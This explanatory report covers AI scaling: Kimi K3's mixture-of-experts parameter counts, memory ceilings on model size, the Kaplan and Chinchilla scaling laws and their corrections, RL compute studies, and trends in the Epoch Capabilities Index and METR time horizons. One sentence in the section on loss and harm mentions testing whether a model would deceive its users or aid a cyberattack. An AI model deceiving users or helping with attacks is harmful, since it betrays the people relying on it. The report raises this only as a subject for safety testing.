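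1. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and all but one contain a large set of experts. According to SemiAnalysis, there are 896 "routed" experts, which the model uses selectively, and 2 "shared" experts, which process every token.
2. When a token reaches one of these layers, the routing component scores the routed experts and sends the token to 16 of them, or one in 56. The model combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, where the token goes to a different set of 16.
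3. If all routed experts are the same size, the published totals reveal how the parameters divide up. Let R be the parameters in routed experts and S all the others, in billions. Then R + S = 2,800 and R/56 + S = 104, so R is about 2,745 and S about 55. For each token, the model uses 49 billion parameters from the chosen experts and the 55 billion that are always active.
4. Arithmetic depends on the active parameters. At 2N FLOP per token, running Kimi K3 takes about 208 billion FLOP per token. A model that used all 2.8 trillion parameters would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as much.
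5. Storage depends on the total. Different tokens need different experts, so the whole model has to be in memory. Kimi K3 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes (TB).

Kimi K3 thus has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs about 40% less arithmetic per token, leaving attention aside.

The table compares models whose developers have published both counts.

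| Model | Released | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 175 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | about 700 | 37 | 19 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 31 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 | 41 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 |

Moonshot AI increased total parameters 2.8-fold in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and active parameters by slightly more. Few other developers have kept up. Moonshot AI says its models were the largest open-weight models (those anyone can download) for nine of the twelve months before Kimi K3. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, also a mixture of experts, followed in October 2026 with 1 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Kimi K3 seems to be the largest open-weight model with a published size. There appears to be no public figure for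 its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Sebastian Raschka ranked as the best open-weight model in December 2026. The figures for Kimi K2 come from Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), and those for Large 3 from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025).

This design also makes the older trends harder to interpret, because some of the first very large models in the 2022 dataset were mixtures of experts. On a chart of total parameters, they are plotted the same way as models that use every parameter for every token.

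### The memory of inference hardware

Extra experts add almost no arithmetic, but memory is the main limit on how many a model can have. In a lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope explains that the time spent on arithmetic depends on a model's active parameters, while the time spent fetching parameters from memory depends on its total parameters. The hardware processes tokens from many users at once, and together those tokens require nearly all the experts.

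The chips that share a fast connection must also hold a cache of intermediate results for each user's text. Until recently, these chips were grouped in servers of eight. A server of Nvidia H100s has 0.64 TB of memory, less than half the size of Kimi K3's parameters. Newer systems connect 72 chips in one rack. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* lists 13.4 TB of memory for Nvidia's GB200 rack and 20.7 TB for the GB300.

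In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) derived a ceiling on model size from these constraints. He assumed that developers want to generate up to 80 tokens per second for each user and that predicting several tokens at once makes generation three times as fast. Each pass through the model must then finish in 37.5 milliseconds. A large model can be split across several systems that each token passes through in turn, but every extra system adds reading time.

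Suppose that a system takes T milliseconds to read its whole memory, and that parameters fill half of it and the cache the other half. With N systems, a token waits N × T/2 for the parameters. It waits another T/2 in total for the cache, because each system reads only the part belonging to the users it is currently serving. The limit is therefore

(N + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5, or N ≤ 75/T − 1

For a GB200 rack, T is 24 milliseconds, so N can be at most 2. A 4-bit parameter takes half a byte and parameters fill half the memory, so the maximum number of parameters equals the combined memory in bytes. The table compares this maximum with the model size that Nesov thinks would make the best use of each year's training compute, assuming eight total parameters for every active one.

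| Year | Hardware | T (ms) | Systems | Memory per system (TB) | Ceiling (trillions of parameters) | Best size for the compute (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 20 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | H200 server | 30 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 24 | 2 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 7.2 |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 36 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

By this calculation, memory was the tightest constraint in 2024, when leading models were probably at their smallest. The ceiling then rose about 25-fold in a year. More memory doesn't always raise the ceiling. A GB300 rack holds more data than a GB200 rack but reads it at the same speed, so only one fits within the time limit.

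Developers can exceed these ceilings by accepting slower or more expensive service, and GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters would have been above the ceiling for 2023. One of the assumptions doesn't hold for DeepSeek V3, because its experts are spread across servers. The last column is much less certain than the ceilings because it depends on Nesov's estimates of secret training runs, which predate Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026.

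### Estimates for closed models

After that disclosure, Nesov lowered his guess for the Claude Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN, from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion. The best number of active parameters grows with the square root of compute, so cutting the compute estimate to a quarter halves the size. Nesov also halved the number of training tokens he assumed per parameter, which raises the size by a factor of about 1.4.

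Another method estimates the sizes of closed models from their knowledge of obscure facts. Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, tested 89 open-weight models on 1,400 factual questions and fitted a line relating their scores to the logarithm of their total parameters. He used the line to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, who re-ran his analysis in 2026, found that his code had raised negative scores to zero, which inflated small models' scores, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

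A small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated size. In Li's original fit, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the score by only 0.147, so a score that is 0.05 too high more than doubles the estimate. Benjamin and Lawrence take the sixfold change as evidence that the original method was fragile, and they don't regard their own figure as the true size of GPT-5.5 either. Estimates for older models also disagree. Li estimated that GPT-4o had 720 billion parameters, more than three times Erdil's figure.

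### Parameter counts and capability

In Li's data, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in mixture-of-experts models' factual scores, while active parameters explained 51%. The number of facts a model can store apparently depends more on its total parameters than on how many it uses at a time.

For models of a given size, factual recall did not improve between 2023 and April 2026. Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran this part of the analysis in several ways and got the same result each time. Over the same period, such models improved greatly on benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning and on programming benchmarks. Llama 3.3, for example, outscored the original GPT-4 despite being about a twenty-fifth of its rumoured size. Parameter count is therefore a fair guide to how many obscure facts a model can recall but a poor guide to how well it solves problems, especially when comparing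 models from different years.

A smaller model may also have had far more training. Kimi K2 has less than a fifth as many active parameters as GPT-3, but Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 52 times as many. By the 6ND rule, its pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than nine times as much as GPT-3's. Reinforcement learning can then improve a model further without adding parameters.

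## What controlled scaling experiments show

In controlled experiments, more training compute lowers a language model's pretraining loss by an amount that researchers can predict from a simple formula. Teams in 2020 and 2022 agreed on this but disagreed about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. It is harder to predict how much a lower loss will improve the model's skills. Experiments on the reinforcement learning stage are more recent and cover a much narrower range of compute.

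Growth trends alone can't show what compute contributes, because newer models usually have better data and methods as well as more compute. In a controlled experiment, researchers train a series of models with the same design, kind of text and procedure, and change only the number of parameters, tokens, or both. They then fit a curve to the models' losses. If nothing else differs, the change in scale must have caused the change in loss, at least within the range tested.

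### Loss as a power of compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. For each amount of compute, they looked for the lowest loss that any model had reached. On a chart with logarithmic axes for both loss and compute, these best results lay close to a straight line, which means that loss follows a power law:

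L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends partly on how the model divides text into tokens. Dividing the loss at 10C by the loss at C cancels the constant and leaves 10^−0.05, or 0.891, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The next tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months and a millionfold increase takes more than eight years.

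The power law relating loss to compute held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues found similar power laws for parameters and data. Doubling the parameters cut loss by about 5% when the model had plenty of training text, and doubling the text cut it by about 6% when the model was large enough to use it.

Kaplan and colleagues found that most details of a model's shape hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on books and Wikipedia fell in step with loss on the web text used for training. The basic design did matter. LSTMs, an older type of network, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. A scaling law therefore describes one family of models, and a better design can reach lower loss at the same scale. Kaplan and colleagues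 had no theory to explain their power laws, and they warned that this made it hard to know when the laws could be trusted.

### Dividing compute between size and text

By the 6ND rule, a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the size of a model must halve the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

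Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold.

In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) used nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes and gave the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the same compute. Final loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models lacked the capacity to make full use of the text and the largest had seen too little of it. The researchers fitted a line through the lowest points of the nine curves and found that the best model size grew as compute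 to the power of 0.49. A second method, which used entire training curves, gave 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found 0.73.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, however many tokens each was meant to see. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so their comparison between small and large budgets was distorted. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of those in the later study had more than 500 million. Kaplan and colleagues had treated the choice of schedule as harmless, but it changed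 their conclusion and led developers to build oversized models for two years.

### The predicted loss of Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that gives the loss for any combination of parameters N and tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on limited text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

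The smaller model that outperformed Gopher on the same compute is called Chinchilla. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives

Gopher: 1.69 + 406.4/(2.8 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(3 × 10^11)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

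Limited training text adds about five times as much to Gopher's predicted loss as limited model size does. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises predicted loss by 0.03, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.09.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) lacked the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points badly, and its margins of error were implausibly small. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

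There were two causes. The fitting software had stopped before it reached the best solution, as the original team later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table shows how they change the predictions.

| Constants | Model | E | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
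|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Published | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Corrected | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Corrected | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The correction leaves Chinchilla ahead but cuts its predicted advantage by about half, from 0.057 to 0.026. It also resolves a contradiction in the original work. At the best division of compute, making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter should leave the loss unchanged. The first change lowers the size penalty by α%, and the second raises the text penalty by β%, so the optimum is where

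α × size penalty = β × text penalty

For Chinchilla, the corrected constants give 0.028 on both sides. The published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that Chinchilla was trained on far too little text. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team's other two methods pointed to about 20, the ratio it used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula also gives about 20, so the practical advice still holds even though the most widely quoted version of the formula does not.

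Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did worse than Gopher in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens. It was also trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material.

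### Beyond the tested range

Fixed-budget experiments stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Training Chinchilla took about 190 times as much compute, and Grok 4 is estimated to have taken nearly 900 times as much as Chinchilla. A formula that fits small runs almost perfectly can still be inaccurate for much larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on several collections of training runs. On two of them, the formula explained more than 99% of the variation in loss within the fitted range, but its error was three to six times larger on runs far outside that range.

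Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling law to fail eventually, because their recipe increased text so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would drop below the loss achievable with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. The largest training runs have since gone well past the top of that range. Developers avoided the problem, at least in part, by using much more text than the recipe called for.

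The two formulas also imply very different gains for large models. In Kaplan and colleagues' law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by 11%, with no floor. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, the corrected 2022 formula gives a fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.92, or less than 3%. Most of the remaining loss is the unavoidable floor, E. The avoidable part falls by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. The estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, so the amount of avoidable loss left is not known precisely.

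Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that, at high compute budgets, the best model size seemed to grow more slowly than their power law implied, so the law may overestimate how large models should be. None of their runs used the same data twice, so they did not test what happens when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat it.

### From loss to skills

A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain on a benchmark. Chinchilla's predicted loss was less than 3% below Gopher's, but it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. The formula gives no way to calculate the MMLU gain from the fall in loss. Experts didn't foresee the gain either. In a forecasting exercise, 73 forecasters had on average expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% more than a year before that date.

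Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do. Two years later, Wei and colleagues collected apparent examples and called them emergent abilities. By their definition, which *Emergence* (2025) quotes, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On such a task, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then improve sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples. If abilities do appear this way, it is hard to predict what a larger model will do from tests on small ones.

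Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same, independent chance of getting each token right. The table shows what happens as that chance rises.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
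|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |

The first two columns change steadily, but the score in the last column stays near zero and then climbs steeply. On a test with 50 questions, the first three models would probably score zero or close to it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many reported jumps disappeared when they switched to a smoother measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

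The jump still matters, because someone who needs a working program or a correct sum gets little value from an answer in which seven out of ten tokens are right. But researchers can sometimes detect progress before the headline score improves.

Later work has moved the dispute from model size to pretraining loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains under smoother measures. They proposed defining emergence by loss, so that a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly are treated as equivalent if their losses match. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes other researchers who attribute many of the jumps to models gradually getting better at using examples in the prompt, or to later training in following instructions.

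There is strong evidence that loss and average skill go together. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 language models on 12 benchmarks, which found a correlation of about −0.95 between benchmark scores and loss per character. (Measuring loss per character allows comparison between models that divide text into different tokens.) But the comparison used finished models, so better data may have improved both. It also provides little information about any single skill. Researchers have tried to forecast the threshold at which an ability appears by training small models on the task itself, which makes the ability appear earlier, and then extrapolating. Developers still have no general method for predicting which new abilities will come with the next fall in loss.

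Loss is an even weaker guide to harm. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 pieces of text with each of their two large models and used software to score them for toxicity, such as insults and threats. The average score was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a negligible difference, even though Chinchilla was clearly the better model. Toxicity is also a narrow kind of harm. Researchers have to test directly whether a model could help with a cyberattack or would deceive its users.

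### Experiments on the RL stage

Pretraining scaling laws don't cover the RL stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the first large study of how RL results depend on compute. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour).

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and maths problems whose answers a computer could check. The researchers set aside 1,000 problems and, at regular intervals, had the model attempt each one 16 times. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeeded. Since it can't exceed 100%, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

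R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, which is close to the value for the team's final method in one comparison, the model has made 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

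When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it closely matched the results of the next 50,000. A larger mixture-of-experts model also followed its forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. But these forecasts extended the curve only two to three times, while Kaplan and colleagues' law covered a hundred-million-fold range.

The ceiling depended heavily on the method. Using more precise numbers in one part of the calculation raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones. The larger starting model also overtook the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute. The same amount of RL compute can therefore produce different gains in ability,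 depending on the method and the starting model.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that the returns were nonetheless poor. He compared two charts OpenAI had published of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition. One chart varied the compute used for RL, and the other varied inference compute, which lets the model think for longer before it answers. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate shown for RL, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3, the successor to o1, fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

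Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times as much inference compute gives a similar gain. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would take 1,000,000 times as much RL compute to match one of these steps.

Companies could at first increase RL compute many times over without adding much to total training compute, because they had started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or by 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, or 5.5-fold. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that other companies were close to it. He expected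 perhaps one more tenfold increase before further gains from RL required large increases in total compute.

Ord's arithmetic is sound, but the exchange rates he uses are rough. He read them off company charts, some of which had no numbers on the compute axis, and they rest mostly on one company's models and a few benchmarks. The models he compared may have differed in more than RL compute. His calculation also assumes that the RL method and the pretrained model stay the same, and Khatri and colleagues found that improving either can greatly increase what RL achieves.

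Experiments by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) support this last objection. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they used chess to study both stages together, because chess models take little compute to train and a computer can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

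Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of RL. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster during RL. As compute budgets grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text, where longer pretraining led to better results and faster gains from RL. If this holds for frontier models, a developer who increases both kinds of compute will gain more than Ord's figures for RL alone suggest. Whether it holds is very uncertain, because the largest pretraining run in the chess experiments used about one five-thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

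It is less clear how far RL gains carry over to other tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. RL also sometimes narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. On several maths benchmarks, the trained models were more likely than the originals to succeed on a single attempt, but solved fewer problems when each model had 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved, however, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

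Cheng and colleagues also compared two formulas for how performance grows with RL compute, the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute. The two were often almost identical within the fitted range, but only the S-curve eventually levels off. When the researchers trained the larger model for nearly twice as long, the version trained only on maths stayed closer to the line, while a version trained on maths and coding followed the S-curve. Forecasts were reliable for maths and for average scores but less so for coding and planning. A developer therefore can't tell from a good fit to early results whether performance is about to level off.

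Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they trained small networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score was hard to extrapolate. Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, were easier to extrapolate. The researchers calculated them by comparing which of two networks scored higher on the same set of levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and the trend gave good forecasts for runs with up to 100 times more compute. In Craftax, however, the best network size fell over part of the range as compute increased. Zheng and colleagues connect this to a known problem in which progress on one part of a task holds up learning on another.

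## How capability scores and loss have moved across successive models

Since late 2024, the capability scores of the best AI models have risen about twice as fast as before. For most of that time, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. It then fell steeply in 2026, without a matching jump in capability scores. Trends across released models are harder to interpret than controlled experiments because developers change compute, data and training methods at the same time.

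### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can track progress only for a while, because early models fail almost every question and a few years later the best models answer almost all of them correctly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, which is possible because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. In a common version, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

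expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Software looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. A made-up example with a = 1 shows how the overlaps link the tests:

1. Model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. By the formula, A is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and level with the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 2 units more difficult.
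2. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%. That puts B 1 unit above the hard benchmark, and therefore 1 unit above A.
3. B is then 3 units above the easy benchmark, so the formula predicts a score of 95% on a test that B has never taken.

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, adds the company's internal tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the AECI, researchers can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks.

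Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. The scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80.

Small differences in score don't mean much. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, runs from about 141 to 144, and the one for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 152 to 158. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry) describes a new statistical method that gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Switching to the new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

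A model's general score also doesn't show how its performance varies by domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 2 points lower than Astra overall but 3 points higher on software engineering.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in more familiar units of time. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

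METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then runs the AI model six times on every task. Longer tasks tend to have lower success rates, and METR fits a curve to this decline. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, the chance of success on a task of length t is

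p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b is how steeply success declines and h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. A demand for greater reliability shortens the horizon. With b = 1, for instance, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and a model's chances vary from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. The human times are those of capable people new to the project, who would be slower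 than its regular staff.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated this estimate in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives the doubling times for both sets of tasks and, for the newer set, the equivalent yearly growth.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Growth per year, new tasks |
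|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17× |

METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 89 days, but it covers only two years of models, and METR gives no interval for it. The estimate of 131 days has an interval of 107 to 161 days. Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks. Measured on the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper for the same models.

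METR measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Plausible systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number does not affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

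The newest models are now too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its results in December 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. If the frontier horizon doubled every 89 days, it would rise from there to 16 hours in less than five months. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR now also has its own capability index, the MCI.

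### The change of pace in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which use RL to learn to work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, had an ECI score of 137. Since then the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, breaking Astra's record of 169. A rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would have reached about 167 by then, so Fable is above the trend. Bogaart and colleagues also report this, but caution that it is a single data point.

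The estimated pace depends on the method and the dates. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward, in three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A trend with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit doesn't prove that progress accelerated. Epoch therefore fitted several kinds of curve to part of the data and checked how well each predicted results not yet used. Two separate straight lines predicted all three measures best, ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which steepens continuously.

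This is good evidence that the pace changed, and that the change was closer to a step than to continuous acceleration, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models because of the timing, but companies were changing other things in 2024 too. The three measures also aren't independent, since they cover many of the same models and test some of the same skills.

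In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores kept to their old trend until late 2025, when their growth rate roughly doubled as well. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and then led the field for a while. If large-scale RL caused OpenAI's acceleration, the simplest explanation for Anthropic's is that the company made the same change a year later.

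METR, by contrast, thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

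*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with different sets of models. The scores fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, about as well as they fit a simple doubling of pace. METR argues against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by faster growth. With so few models, the slope depends heavily on which ones are included.

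### Capability scores and training compute

Researchers have also tried to predict benchmark scores from training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two methods. The simpler one fits a curve relating the logarithm of training compute to a benchmark score. The other first predicts a general measure of capability, such as an Elo rating or the combination of benchmark results that best separates the models, and then uses an S-shaped curve to convert it into a score on a specific benchmark. The extra step can help with a new benchmark that few models have taken, because the general measure draws on results from many older ones.

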